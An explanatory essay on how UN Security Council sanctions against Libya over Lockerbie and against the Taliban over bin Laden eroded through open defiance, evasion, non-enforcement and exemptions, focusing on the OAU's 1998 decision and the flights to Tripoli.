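# How sanctions coalitions against harbouring states erode through defiance and evasion

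## What the sanctions on Libya and the Taliban required of other states

States use international sanctions to put pressure on another state, or on a group inside it, by restricting trade, finance, travel or diplomatic contact rather than using armed force. Some sanctions target a harbouring state, which is one that shelters a person, a group or a technical system that others want it to surrender or shut down. In 1992 the UN Security Council, the body with the main responsibility for international peace, sanctioned Libya for refusing to give up two men suspected of bombing an airliner. In 1999 it sanctioned the Taliban, the movement then in control of most of Afghanistan, for sheltering Osama bin Laden.

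Sponsor states propose sanctions and bear most of the political burden of keeping them. For Libya these were the United States, Britain and France, and for the Taliban they were chiefly the United States and Russia. The sanctions coalition includes every state with a duty, or a declared commitment, to apply the same sanctions against the same target. For mandatory Security Council sanctions, that means every UN member. A third state is one that is neither sponsor nor target but whose compliance the sanctions require. The sanctions on Libya could work only if African aviation authorities turned aircraft away, and those on the Taliban only if customs officers on the Pakistani border searched lorries.

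### The legal duty and the missing police

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Once the Council has determined that a threat to the peace exists, Article 41, in Chapter VII, allows it to order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or air links. The Charter never calls these measures "sanctions", according to a United Nations interview with the sanctions scholar Thomas Biersteker, but they are mandatory for all members, including those that abstained in the vote. Over both Libya and the Taliban, the Council told states to act regardless of any contract, licence or other agreement already in force. A state that runs into "special economic problems" through applying sanctions has a right under Article 50 to consult the Council about them, but the article does not provide for compensation.

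The Council has no forces of its own to send when a state ignores it. The drafters of the Charter meant to give it troops through agreements under Article 43, which would place national forces at its call. No state ever concluded one, and the Council has relied on ad hoc coalitions instead (Levin, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, 2024). Such coalitions sometimes enforce sanctions, as in 1990, when states with warships near Iraq were policing the embargo there, according to the United Nations record of practice. The Council authorised nothing of the kind against Libya or the Taliban. In *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005), a study of the Libyan case, Hurd argues that because the Council cannot force governments to implement sanctions, it depends on their willingness, which legal compulsion alone often fails to produce.

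The Security Council sets up a committee to handle the day-to-day work of each sanctions regime, with the same fifteen member states as the Council. The committee for the Taliban sanctions had fairly typical duties. It asked states what they had done to implement the sanctions, considered reports of violations, recommended responses, designated the aircraft and funds that the measures covered, and ruled on requests for exemptions. It could not punish anyone; the Council called on states to prosecute violators in their own courts.

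The committee also had no inspectors. Harvard Law School's PILAC programme dates the spread of expert panels that monitor sanctions to the 1990s, when the need for independent monitoring became clear. For the Taliban sanctions, the Council did not ask for a standing monitoring group until July 2001, and the Secretary-General appointed its members on 18 September, a week after al-Qaida's attacks on the United States. Until then the committee relied heavily on what governments chose to tell it. In January 2001 its chairman asked every state to report on its measures. By the end of October, 64 had replied, about a third of the membership, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 17 January 2002 from the Chairman* (2002). Many of the other states probably had no dealings with the Taliban at all, so their silence is weak evidence of a breach. But without their reports, the committee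 had little basis for judging which states were complying.

### The two regimes

The Council built the two regimes in five resolutions.

| Resolution | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | What other states had to do | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 731 (Libya), 21 January 1992 | 15–0–0 | Encourage Libya to meet the sponsors' requests | Everything: no sanctions yet |
| 748 (Libya), 31 March 1992 | 10–0–5 | Ban flights to and from Libya; stop supplying arms and aircraft parts; cut Libyan diplomatic staff | Oil, most other trade, travel by land and sea |
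| 883 (Libya), 11 November 1993 | 11–0–4 | Freeze some Libyan assets; stop supplying certain oil equipment; tighten the flight ban | Oil sales and the income from them |
| 1267 (Taliban), 15 October 1999 | 15–0–0 | Refuse take-off and landing to Taliban aircraft; freeze Taliban funds | Arms, ordinary trade, other operators' flights |
| 1333 (Taliban), 19 December 2000 | 13–0–2 | Stop arms and military advice; ban flights to and from Taliban territory; close Taliban offices; freeze bin Laden's assets | Ordinary trade, most travel by land |

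The Libyan case began with the bombing of two airliners: Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people, and the French UTA flight 772 over Niger in September 1989, which killed 170. In November 1991 the United States and Britain demanded that Libya surrender the Lockerbie suspects for trial, disclose all it knew and pay compensation. Together with France, they also demanded that it give up terrorism. The sponsors wanted their first Security Council resolution to pass unanimously so that they could present the dispute as Libya against the world. As Hurd recounts, they delayed it from December 1991 to January 1992 so that the Council terms of Cuba and Yemen, two likely "no" votes, would expire first.

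The UN Security Council's unanimity on Libya lasted ten weeks, until the sponsors proposed sanctions and China, India and three African states (Cape Verde, Morocco and Zimbabwe) abstained. China, Djibouti, Morocco and Pakistan abstained on the second round in 1993. The Council's *Resolution 748* (1992) required every state, from 15 April 1992, to refuse take-off, landing and overflight to any aircraft flying to or from Libya, whoever owned it. The only exception was for flights that the sanctions committee had approved on grounds of "significant humanitarian need". States also had to stop servicing and insuring Libyan aircraft and close the offices of Libyan Arab Airlines.

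The Council did not ban purchases of Libyan crude, which made up 85 percent of the value of Libya's exports in 1991, because, Hurd writes, several large European countries depended on it: Spain, Germany, France and Italy, which took about a quarter of its oil imports from Libya. France had also sponsored the sanctions. An oil embargo would have cost the United States little, since it had banned imports of Libyan oil in 1982. The closest the Council came to an oil embargo was its 1993 ban on oil equipment. The trade weekly MEES wrote in *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993) that a shortage of parts might in time hamper exports. When a UN mission visited Tripoli in December 1997, Libyan officials complained at length about the flight ban, raised the oil sector once and never mentioned the arms embargo, according to the mission's report in the UN Security Council's *Letter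 dated 15 January 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998).

Under resolution 748, the sanctions on Libya were to last until the Security Council decided that Libya had complied. The Council reviewed them every 120 days, but lifting them required a new decision, which any permanent member, including the United States and Britain, could veto. Twice in 1992, the Council's president reported "no agreement" on changing the sanctions. A third state that had come to think them unjust could argue for ending them but could not lawfully stop applying them in the meantime.

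The Libyan case ended in a compromise. In 1998 the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in the Netherlands, and Libya handed over the two men in April 1999. The Council then suspended the sanctions and formally ended them in 2003.

By then American prosecutors had indicted bin Laden for the bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998, and the Council demanded that the Taliban turn him over to a country that would bring him to justice. The first measures, which took effect on 14 November 1999, were narrow. The flight ban covered only aircraft that the Taliban owned or leased, or that were operated by or for them, so a foreign airline could still fly to Kabul. The freeze covered funds that the committee designated, and the committee's list dates from April 2000, five months later. The first resolution contained no arms embargo (Arms Control Association, 2001).

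Some members voted reluctantly for the sanctions on the Taliban. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999) records Malaysia's delegate voting in favour "with a heavy heart", out of concern for ordinary Afghans, and China's delegate agreeing with him. Afghanistan's delegate welcomed the sanctions, since he represented the government the Taliban had driven out.

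A year later, in December 2000, both doubters abstained on a resolution that extended the flight ban to all aircraft going to or coming from Taliban territory, much as in Libya. The resolution also put an arms embargo on the Taliban but not on their opponents in the civil war. Malaysia's delegate said that this compromised the Council's neutrality. Russia's delegate replied that the Taliban were counting on a military solution and letting terrorists use their territory. France had pressed for a time limit, and the wider measures, unlike the Libyan ones, would lapse after twelve months unless the Council renewed them. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Wide New Measures Against Taliban Authorities in Afghanistan* (2000), the American delegate told the Council that the sanctions "did not cut off trade with Afghanistan". Lorries could still carry fuel and consumer goods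 across the border, and the Council set no limit on this traffic.

The Taliban never surrendered bin Laden. An American-led military campaign drove them from power after the attacks of 11 September 2001, before the twelve months ended.

### Coercion and containment

Sanctions can aim to coerce a target into changing its conduct, or to contain it by denying it the means to do harm, whatever it decides. Sanctions that fail at one aim may succeed at the other. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* makes nearly the same distinction, between coercing a target and constraining its access to critical goods and funds, and adds a third purpose, signalling disapproval and stigmatising the target.

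The sanctions on Libya were mostly coercive, though the arms embargo also helped somewhat to contain the government. The ban on passenger flights was meant to make refusal expensive and humiliating, since it could do little to stop the government from planting bombs. The first Taliban resolution took the same form, with a demand, a deadline and a promise to lift the measures once the Taliban complied. The second combined coercion and containment. Its embargo on arms and military advisers and its ban on acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, would have weakened the Taliban even with bin Laden still in Kandahar, had they worked.

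UN targeted sanctions have been better at constraining their targets than at changing their behaviour, though their record is not good on either. A study cited in a United Nations fact sheet (2023) judged them effective at constraining the target in 28 percent of cases and at coercing a change of behaviour in 10 percent. This gap is what one would expect if it is easier to hinder a course of action than to make a government abandon it.

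### Telling the kinds of erosion apart

Three questions sort out what a third state is doing when goods, money or aircraft reach the target.

| | Is the act public? | Does the state claim a right to do it? | Does it bring the target material help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open defiance | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, often little |
| Evasion | No: the state conceals or denies it | No | Usually |
| Non-enforcement | Sometimes | No | Yes, mostly through private traders |
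| Exemption | Yes | Yes, by the committee's permission | Some, within set limits |

Open defiance means breaking sanctions publicly while claiming to be justified, as African leaders did in 1998 when they announced that they would stop observing the flight ban on Libya. Evasion means getting goods, money or travel past sanctions while concealing or denying it. According to a United Nations press release on a Council debate in June 2001, Afghanistan's delegate accused Pakistan of arming the Taliban in breach of both resolutions. Pakistan's delegate called the allegations baseless and said that his country would continue to comply, although it opposed sanctions on principle.

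The third question in the table connects these labels to the two aims. A president's flight to Tripoli adds nothing to Libya's arsenal, so it barely affects containment, but it may persuade the Libyan government that it can wait out the sanctions. A concealed load of ammunition weakens containment first.

Non-enforcement is a state's failure to stop evasion on its own territory, whether from unwillingness or incapacity. Outsiders often struggle to tell which is the cause, but the remedy depends on it. In 2001 a UN committee of experts proposed sending customs, border and counter-terrorism specialists to help Afghanistan's neighbours police their frontiers. This would help a government that could not control its border, but would do little about one that was unwilling to. France's delegate told the Council that it had to take the neighbours' statements at face value. The Council may have had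 no other diplomatic choice, since no monitoring could work without the neighbours.

An exemption is permission from the sanctions committee for an act that would otherwise breach the sanctions, so using one does not erode them. In January 2001 the committee granted a Taliban request for 102 round trips by Ariana, the Afghan airline, to carry 13,600 pilgrims to Saudi Arabia, on condition that inspectors could check the aircraft at departure, at a refuelling stop in Sharjah and on arrival. Libya was warier of the procedure. Its officials told the 1997 mission that patients had died waiting for permission to fly, and that the committee did not meet at weekends. The mission replied that Libya had not used the available exemptions and had not yet answered a 1996 World Health Organization proposal for importing vaccines and medicines. The officials usually responded that only an end to the "unjust"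 sanctions would help. Libya may have held back partly because asking for an exemption would have meant conceding that the committee had the authority to refuse one.

Some of what sustained Libya and the Taliban fits none of these four categories because the Council did not prohibit it at the time. An Italian refinery that bought Libyan crude in 1995 broke no UN sanction. Neither did a government that shipped rifles to the Taliban in the summer of 2000, since the arms embargo took effect only on 19 January 2001.

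## Open defiance: the African decision of 1998 and the flights to Tripoli

Governments broke the flight ban more publicly than any other part of the sanctions on Libya, but some of them had begun by asking permission. From 1995 the sanctions committee let EgyptAir, Egypt's national airline, fly Libyan pilgrims to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia for the hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The United Nations' *Libya Sanctions Committee Approves Pilgrimage Flights* (1996) records approval for 45 flights out and 45 back, on terms similar to the previous year's. Egypt had to send the committee each flight's schedule, route and registration number in advance, and Libya could not own any of the aircraft.

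### Libya's test flights of 1997

In January 1997 Libya tried to resume that airline's international flights, citing a dispute over a balloon flight. Steve Fossett had wanted to cross Libyan airspace while ballooning around the world. Libya refused, and a US State Department spokesman criticised it. In a letter of 17 January, Libya told the Security Council that the criticism was "incomprehensible" coming from the country behind the air embargo. It said it would now let Fossett through and that Libyan Arab Airlines would resume flights "to all of the world's countries". Four days later a Libyan aircraft flew from Tripoli to Accra, Ghana. The United Nations' *Security Council Says Libya's Decision to Resume International Flights Is Violation* (1997) records the Council's reply that its resolution had only ever prohibited flights to and from Libya, not flights over it.

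Wlosowicz (1997), the Polish ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee that year, listed its responses to the Accra flight and those that followed in *Letter Dated 31 December 1997 from the Chairman*. After the Accra flight, the committee wrote to Ghana and Libya for further information. On 19 March it approved another 45 EgyptAir pilgrim flights each way, but ten days later a Libyan-registered aircraft flew to Jeddah anyway. Libyan pilgrims already had a lawful way to get there, so the flight looks more like a challenge to the ban than a response to need.

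The Council called the Jeddah flight "totally unacceptable" and told Libya not to make any more such flights, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Flight of Libyan Aircraft to Jeddah Clear Violation* (1997). At the Council's request, the committee sent a note reminding every UN member of its obligations. But neither the Council's statement nor the committee's annual report criticised Saudi Arabia, which had let the aircraft land.

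In May the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, flew to Niger and Nigeria in what the South African newspaper report *Libya violates sanctions* (Mail & Guardian, 1997) described as a flotilla of aircraft. The committee met twice and concluded that the flights were unauthorised and broke the sanctions. The Council's president then read out another statement. Libya called the trip "a religious one, 100 percent" and warned the Council not to interfere. Niger and Nigeria denied knowingly violating anything.

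Because of that denial, the two governments' conduct was not open defiance. They had received Qaddafi publicly but claimed no right to do so, and by pleading ignorance they accepted that the ban applied to them. In 1997 Libya was the only party to these flights that openly rejected the ban. The committee's letters, note and finding of a breach carried no penalty, so a government could let a Libyan aircraft land and face only correspondence.

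### The Arab League, the World Court and the March debate

Arab governments were the first to claim a right to ignore part of the ban. On 21 September 1997 the 22 members of the Arab League agreed to admit flights carrying pilgrims, medicine, the sick, the dead, and Libyan leaders on regional trips. According to the news agency IPS's *Africa Urges Compromise in Libyan Sanctions Row* (1997), the decision formalised a gradual easing already under way; Qaddafi had flown to Cairo for a regional summit the year before. The British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, said the decision "undermines the authority of all U.N. resolutions".

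Four days later President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe took the matter to a special meeting of the Security Council. He spoke as chairman of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, to which every African state except Morocco belonged. He asked the Council to consider Libya's offer to have the suspects tried at the International Court of Justice under Scottish law, but did not announce a breach of the sanctions. Russia's foreign minister supported a compromise. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, ruled one out "when it comes to Libyan terrorism". According to IPS, UN officials said that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had known for some time that resolve to keep the sanctions was weakening, and had suggested "sunset clauses" for long-lasting embargoes.

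A month later President Nelson Mandela of South Africa visited Qaddafi. Mandela flew to Tunisia and went on to Tripoli by road, which the sanctions allowed. This let him show his solidarity with Libya publicly while complying with the resolutions. The presidents who flew in the following year could have taken the same road, so it is hard to explain their flights by a need to get to Tripoli.

The legal dispute moved in Libya's favour on 27 February 1998, when the World Court found that it had jurisdiction over Libya's case against the United States and Britain and that Libya's claims were admissible. Libya had sued in March 1992, four weeks before the Council imposed sanctions. It argued that the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, entitled it to try the suspects itself instead of surrendering them. The Court never decided whether Libya was right, because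 the parties dropped the case in 2003.

Governments disagreed about what the ruling meant when the Council debated the sanctions on 20 March. According to the United Nations (1998) summary of the morning session, the American delegate said that the Court had settled only "technical, procedural issues" and that Libya still had to hand over the two men. Slovenia and Japan took much the same view. Brazil's delegate agreed that the ruling was preliminary, but said that a later judgment on the treaty would inevitably affect how the Council assessed Libya's compliance. Thirty more delegations spoke in the afternoon. According to the United Nations (1998) summary of that session, Ghana's delegate argued that the ruling appeared to weaken the basis for the sanctions. He said it was premature to punish one side if it was in dispute which courts could establish who was responsible.

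The Arab League, with the OAU's support, offered the Council three options for a trial: in a neutral country chosen by the Council, before Scottish judges in The Hague under Scottish law, or before a special tribunal in The Hague. Egypt's delegate warned that the Council's "perfunctory methods of reviewing the sanctions" could in time cause a constitutional crisis. Kuwait was more cautious. Its delegate asked the Council to look favourably on the regional proposals, but added that it was vital for all states to implement all Council resolutions.

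### The decision of June 1998

Less than three months later, on 8–10 June, the OAU's heads of state met in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, and adopted a decision on the Libyan crisis. Libya's ambassador to the UN had the decision circulated to the Security Council through his *Letter Dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Dorda, 1998). The OAU's *Declaration and Decisions Adopted by the Thirty-Fourth Ordinary Session* (1998) contains a nearly identical text.

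The decision has five operative paragraphs and opens with a request that the Council suspend the sanctions until the World Court ruled. This was a large request, since the Court had not yet heard arguments on the merits and a ruling could be years away.

In the next paragraph, OAU members threatened to stop complying with resolutions 748 and 883 altogether "with effect from September 1998" unless the United States and Britain agreed to let the suspects be tried in a neutral third country. The deadline for agreeing was July, when the sanctions were due for their regular review. The drafters wrongly described such a trial as "pursuant to the verdict" of the World Court. The Court had given no verdict and had not addressed where a trial should take place.

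The third paragraph had no condition and took effect at once. On "moral and religious grounds", the OAU and its members would no longer comply with sanctions that touched on religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies or the OAU's own statutory business. The religious and humanitarian wording mainly concerned who had the authority to decide, because the sanctions committee already permitted much of what it covered. The committee had been approving pilgrim flights for three years, and Wlosowicz counted 70 medical evacuation flights that it approved in 1997, up from 63 in 1996. On the eve of the March debate, the committee had also said it was willing to consider proposals for expanding the medical arrangements, according to a United Nations (1998) press release. The part about OAU business went further, because no existing exemption covered presidents travelling for diplomacy.

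In the last two paragraphs, the OAU told a committee of five member states to keep mediating and its secretary-general to monitor implementation and report back. In the version that Libya circulated, he was to report to the next session "of the Security Council". The OAU's own text has only "the Council", which almost certainly means its Council of Ministers.

In June 1998 the OAU heads of state decided to ignore the air embargo on Libya from September unless the sanctions' sponsors accepted a bargain before then. They kept this decision separate from a smaller repudiation that took effect immediately. Many accounts leave out the condition, which makes the decision look like a plain repudiation of the Security Council. The Mail & Guardian's *Mugabe defies Libya ban* (1998) reports the June decision without it. Canada's ambassador, Robert Fowler, told the UN General Assembly in October that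 African leaders had decided "to no longer be bound" by the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Council Still Falls Short of Assembly Idea of Objective Disclosure of Work* (1998).

### The legal case and the reply

The heads of state argued that the Security Council had broken the UN Charter in this case, though they did not deny that it could impose sanctions. Their decision cited three provisions of the Charter. Their argument fits Hurd's broader account of Libya's campaign, in which a weak state used the sponsors' own language of due process and respect for international law against them.

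Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on it. The title of the OAU's decision referred to Libya's quarrel with the United States and Britain, both of which had voted for the two sanctions resolutions. A resolution needs nine votes in favour. Resolution 748 received ten, so it would have failed without those two. Resolution 883 received eleven and would still have passed with nine, unless France, which had its own claim over the UTA bombing, had also been obliged to abstain.

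But parties to a dispute must abstain only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one related provision on regional bodies. The sponsors based resolution 748 on Chapter VII, where parties may vote. The objection fits the earlier resolution 731 better, because Hurd recounts that the sponsors could not get a direct reference to Chapter VII into it. However, resolution 731 imposed no sanctions, and it passed unanimously, so it would have had enough votes even if all three sponsors had abstained.

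Article 33, in Chapter VI of the UN Charter, requires the parties to a dispute to seek a solution first through negotiation, mediation, arbitration, the courts or regional organisations. Libya's delegate said in the March debate that his country had done so by requesting arbitration under the Montreal Convention and taking the matter to the Arab League, the OAU and others, but that the sponsors had turned down every proposal. Under Article 36(3), in the same chapter, the Council should bear in mind when making recommendations that parties should generally refer legal disputes to the World Court. However, Article 33 does not require the Council to wait for the parties, and Article 36(3) covers the Council's recommendations, whereas resolution 748 was a binding decision.

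The sponsors' right to vote therefore depends on whether Lockerbie was a legal dispute between a few states or a threat to international peace. Hurd shows that in 1992 the sponsors presented terrorism as a global threat to forestall the argument that this was a bilateral or legal quarrel, and the British delegate pointed out that the two bombings had killed citizens of more than thirty countries. Libya's delegate answered in 1998 that suspicion of two individuals could hardly threaten the peace years after the event. The Charter leaves that judgment to the Council, including members who are party to the quarrel. This is the most serious part of the African complaint, and the distinction between the two chapters does not remove it, since the sponsors helped to choose the chapter that allowed them to vote.

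Defenders of the sanctions relied on Article 25 of the UN Charter, which obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103, which puts Charter obligations above those under any other treaty. When the UN Security Council (1992) told states to apply the sanctions regardless of their other agreements, it also addressed "all international organizations", which included the OAU. A decision by African heads of state therefore could not release any of them from the sanctions, just as the Montreal Convention could not entitle Libya to keep the suspects. The World Court had provisionally taken the same view of the convention in April 1992, when it refused Libya an emergency order.

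Article 103 ranks the Charter above other treaties, but that does not fully answer the OAU, which was appealing to the Charter itself. Article 25 obliges members to carry out decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and on one reading a decision that breaks the Charter's own rules falls outside that duty. But the Charter gives no court a general power to strike down a Council resolution, and it gives members no right to do so either. If each member could declare void whatever it thought improper, no sanctions would bind anyone who disagreed with them. The sponsors therefore had the better legal case, though they were less secure politically. Fowler called the OAU's decision a "troubling precedent" contrary to clear Charter obligations, but he told the General Assembly in the same speech that the Council could lead only with the continuing consent of the membership.

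### Who flew, and under which clause

African and Egyptian leaders began flying to Tripoli within weeks.

| Date | Visitor | Committee's permission |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 1998 | Hosni Mubarak, president of Egypt | Granted |
| 20 July 1998 | Blaise Compaoré, president of Burkina Faso | None |
| By 18 September 1998 | Several flights that the Council discussed without publicly naming the states | None |
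| 21 November 1998 | Robert Mugabe, president of Zimbabwe | None |
| 25–26 December 1998 | Laurent Kabila, president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo | None reported |
| 27 December 1998 | Yoweri Museveni, president of Uganda | None |
| 15 February 1999 | Amr Moussa, foreign minister of Egypt | Withheld |

The list is certainly incomplete. MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998) reports that by late July three African leaders, including Compaoré, had defied the ban by flying straight into Libya, and that Libya was calling on Arab states to do the same. The September clause could not justify these visits, since it had not yet come into force. The clause on OAU business perhaps could. Compaoré had hosted the June summit and was now the OAU's chairman, so he could present almost any talks with Qaddafi as the organisation's work.

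Whether the September clause took effect depends on how one reads the deadline. July passed without the sponsors agreeing to a neutral venue, so on a strict reading they had refused, and full non-compliance began on 1 September. But on 24 August the United States and Britain proposed a trial in the Netherlands. MEES's *UN Will Lift Sanctions As Soon As Libyan Suspects Handed Over* (1998) reports that the Council voted 15–0 three days later to suspend the sanctions once Libya delivered the two men. The plan for Scottish judges to try them there under Scottish law closely matched one of the three options that the Arab League and the OAU had supported in March. If the clause was meant to get the sponsors to accept a neutral venue, they had done so before 1 September.

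The OAU's decision did not say who would rule on this, and its members' conduct is mixed evidence of whether they expected to stop complying. Three OAU members, Kenya, Gabon and the Gambia, held seats on the Council in August and voted for the resolution, which left the sanctions in place until Libya handed over the suspects. That would have been an odd vote for governments that expected to stop complying five days later. Yet the Mail & Guardian reported that the number of African countries breaking the air embargo "escalated sharply" after September. When Mugabe landed in November, Libyan television presented his visit as following from the OAU's decision to stop honouring "unjust sanctions", and Qaddafi praised his "courage".

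The Council and the press recorded individual flights to Tripoli, mostly by presidents coming for talks. Full non-compliance would have meant resuming scheduled flights and releasing Libya's frozen assets. Some of the presidents had business in Libya. Museveni and Kabila were on opposite sides of the war in Congo, which Libya had offered to help settle, and *Museveni Flies to Libya* (Mail & Guardian, 1998) reports that Museveni arrived the day after Kabila left. The September clause therefore seems to have given political cover for visits, and there is little sign that African governments ever carried it out in full.

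Money may have played a part too. In September 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *Col. Qaddafi seeks to lead new club* cited unnamed diplomats who said Libya had given African heads of state large cash gifts for each visit that broke the embargo. The article gives no amounts or recipients. If the diplomats were right, the visitors objected to the sanctions less strongly than the number of flights suggests, though a leader could well have taken the money and still sincerely opposed the sanctions.

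As the flights multiplied, the Council's language grew milder. In April 1997 it had called a single Libyan flight to Jeddah "totally unacceptable". The UN Security Council's *Assessment of the Work of the Security Council* (1998) for September 1998 records that on 18 September members discussed several violations, asked the committee's chairman to hold further talks with the states concerned, and had their president express "concern" to the press. Six weeks later, at their regular review of the sanctions, members heard a report on compliance, welcomed progress in explaining the trial arrangements to Libya, and urged it to deliver the suspects, according to the USIS Washington File's *Statement by President of UNSC on Libya Sanctions Oct. 29* (1998). The statement does not criticise any government for flying to Libya, even though Britain held the presidency that month.

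The Council had few other options. Further sanctions against a dozen African states for receiving or making visits would have needed nine votes, and several members already wanted the measures on Libya lifted. With a trial offer under discussion, a quarrel with the governments in touch with Qaddafi might also have deprived the sponsors of useful intermediaries. There is no record of the members giving these reasons, but both would have applied from late August onwards.

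### Permission as an alternative to a breach

Mubarak's flight in July is the hardest of these cases to classify. He had visited Libya many times since 1992, always by road. This time he flew, with several ministers and a medical team, and Egypt said the trip was to check on Qaddafi's health after a hip operation. The Associated Press' *Mubarak gets U.N. exemption to fly to Libya* (1998) quotes a UN spokesman saying that the committee had never approved such a flight before, since it generally gave waivers only for humanitarian purposes. Libya's news agency reported that Qaddafi had returned to normal work the day before Mubarak came. MEES's *Mubarak Flies To Libya With UN OK* (1998) also calls Mubarak the first head of state to receive permission, but dates the flight a day earlier.

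Mubarak's flight did not formally breach the sanctions, because he asked the committee for permission and it agreed, which left its authority over the flight ban intact. But the committee had to read "significant humanitarian need" very generously to cover a president and his ministers visiting a convalescent. One month earlier, the OAU, to which Egypt belonged, had declared humanitarian flights exempt from the ban, so Mubarak had a justification ready if the committee refused. A public breach by Egypt, one of the most important states in both Africa and the Arab world, would have damaged the ban far more than the visit itself did.

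It is reasonable to infer that the committee gave way to avoid a breach, but neither the Associated Press nor MEES reported that Egypt had threatened to fly without permission. The members may simply have been obliging a government that had run the pilgrim flights on the committee's terms for years.

Exemptions had helped the committee before, because each pilgrim or patient it approved left Libya with one fewer grievance to exploit. In March the American delegate told the Council that more Libyans had flown to the hajj under sanctions than at any time before them. According to the October review, the committee was still working to improve the arrangements for hajj flights. Exemptions worked for people who wanted to reach a hospital or Mecca, but they could do much less about presidents who wanted to be seen arriving in Tripoli by air. The sanctions were meant to isolate Libya's government,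 and each approved visit would have reduced that isolation.

Approving flights also did little to keep other leaders within the rules. Compaoré landed eleven days after Mubarak, and diplomats on the committee said he had no permission. In February 1999, Egypt notified the committee over a weekend that its foreign minister, Amr Moussa, would fly to Tripoli that Monday. The United States blocked approval, and Britain delayed its answer while it asked whether the trip had a humanitarian motive, according to committee sources in the Mail & Guardian's *Egypt Busts Sanctions* (1999). Moussa flew to Tripoli and back without the committee's approval, which Egypt had waited for the previous July.

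## Did defiance force the sponsors to settle?

By the time Moussa flew to Tripoli in February 1999, the United States and Britain had already stopped insisting that the two Lockerbie suspects be tried in an American or Scottish court, a demand they had defended through six years of sanctions. On 24 August 1998 they offered a trial in the Netherlands, with three Scottish judges instead of the usual jury, according to a United Nations statement issued that day (1998). Albright called this "take it or leave it", the Mail & Guardian's *US, Britain to try Lockerbie in The Hague* (1998) reported. IPS's *UN-LIBYA* (1998) described the offer as a reversal and suggested that the two governments might have had no choice.

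### Hurd's argument

Hurd makes the fullest case that defiance caused this reversal. His argument turns on legitimacy, by which he means a government's belief that a rule or institution deserves obedience, whether or not that belief is well founded. It has five steps:

1. Sanctions depend on third states thinking them legitimate.
2. Libya gave those states a respectable legal reason to stop complying. It argued that the sanctions punished it before any trial, bypassed the Montreal Convention and ignored the wishes of the OAU, the Arab League and other organisations.
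3. Sympathetic governments then broke the flight ban in public. Hurd found no evidence that their aircraft carried significant prohibited cargo, but the flights showed governments ignoring the Council's orders.
4. The United States and Britain relied on the Council's authority for much else besides Libya. If the Council went on defending sanctions that existed only on paper, it would lose some of that authority.
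5. They therefore gave up their insistence on a trial in their own courts.

Libya did not have to mean what it said for this to work, as long as the governments listening cared about due process.

Compliance was good in the early years, even in countries such as Egypt and Iran that one might have expected to oppose the sanctions. Hurd gives three reasons: the Council had authority, the sanctions were largely symbolic because they left out oil, and the sponsors were willing to put pressure on governments that wavered. His account is therefore also consistent with a simpler view, that governments complied while they had little to lose by it and the sponsors were pressing them.

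Hurd's evidence that Libya's arguments had an effect is who defected and how. The defectors were mostly small, undemocratic African states with their own reasons for siding with Libya. They had never been strongly committed to the sanctions, so a legal justification that made a breach politically easier could be enough to persuade them to defect. Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic sent flights in September 1998 for the anniversary of the Libyan revolution, and the Gambia sent one a few days later. They flew openly, which Hurd takes as a sign that they thought they could defend the flights.

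Money could also explain this pattern. Hurd himself notes a report that the Gambian flight was a thank-you to Libya for paying Gambia's overdue UN contributions. *An End to the Lockerbie Morass?* (Takeyh 1999) describes a Libyan bank and an investment company set up to fund development in sub-Saharan Africa. A government that Libya had paid would also fly openly, because Libya wanted the publicity.

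Libya's behaviour is better evidence for Hurd's argument. Libya hid its smuggling through foreign companies, which was materially useful, but publicised other governments' breaches as widely as it could. It even counted Mubarak's flight as a breach, although the flight had been authorised. The American government sometimes chose not to raise breaches in the sanctions committee because it feared that doing so would win Libya more support. Both governments evidently thought the political effect of the flights mattered more than what the aircraft carried.

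Libya's improved conduct also gave some third states a reason, largely independent of its rhetoric, to ease the sanctions. Jentleson and Whytock write in *Who “Won” Libya?*, a study of American policy from 1981 to 2003, that more restrained behaviour in the region had put Qaddafi back in favour with the OAU and the Arab League. The US State Department acknowledged in the 1990s that Libyan terrorism had decreased substantially. Governments that saw Libya already meeting some of the demands could justify easing the sanctions even if they rejected its reading of the Charter.

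### The order of events

Most of the flights came too late to have caused the offer of 24 August, including all six that Hurd lists for September. Before then there had been Libya's own flights of 1997, two Italian aircraft that reportedly landed in April 1998, and the visits by Compaoré and two other African leaders in July.

The sponsors had begun to reconsider even earlier. Albright wrote in her memoirs, quoted by Jentleson and Whytock, that the administration began to consider other options "as our prospects for maintaining sanctions dimmed". She discussed them with Cook over Christmas 1997, and months of legal and political argument followed. By that Christmas, the Arab League had decided to admit some flights, Russia had called for a compromise and Mandela had supported one, but the OAU did not issue its ultimatum until six months later.

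This order of events weakens the part of Hurd's argument that relies on the flights, but it supports his broader claim that the sponsors were reacting to a loss of support. By late 1997 the sponsors had seen few breaches by other governments but could expect many more. Hurd quotes the political scientist Tim Niblock as saying that by 1997 African and possibly Arab governments were intent on flouting the sanctions, and that the whole sanctions regime might collapse.

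Hurd attributes the exact timing of the offer to the Italian flights, which suggested that European governments were losing patience, and to the tenth anniversary of the bombing in December 1998, when the sponsors expected some of the victims' families to call for more flexibility. The OAU's ultimatum, which set deadlines in July and September, fits the date better. In July the two governments let it be known that they might accept a trial in a third country, and they made the offer a week before September began. However, neither government cited the ultimatum as its reason, and the legal work alone could have taken until August.

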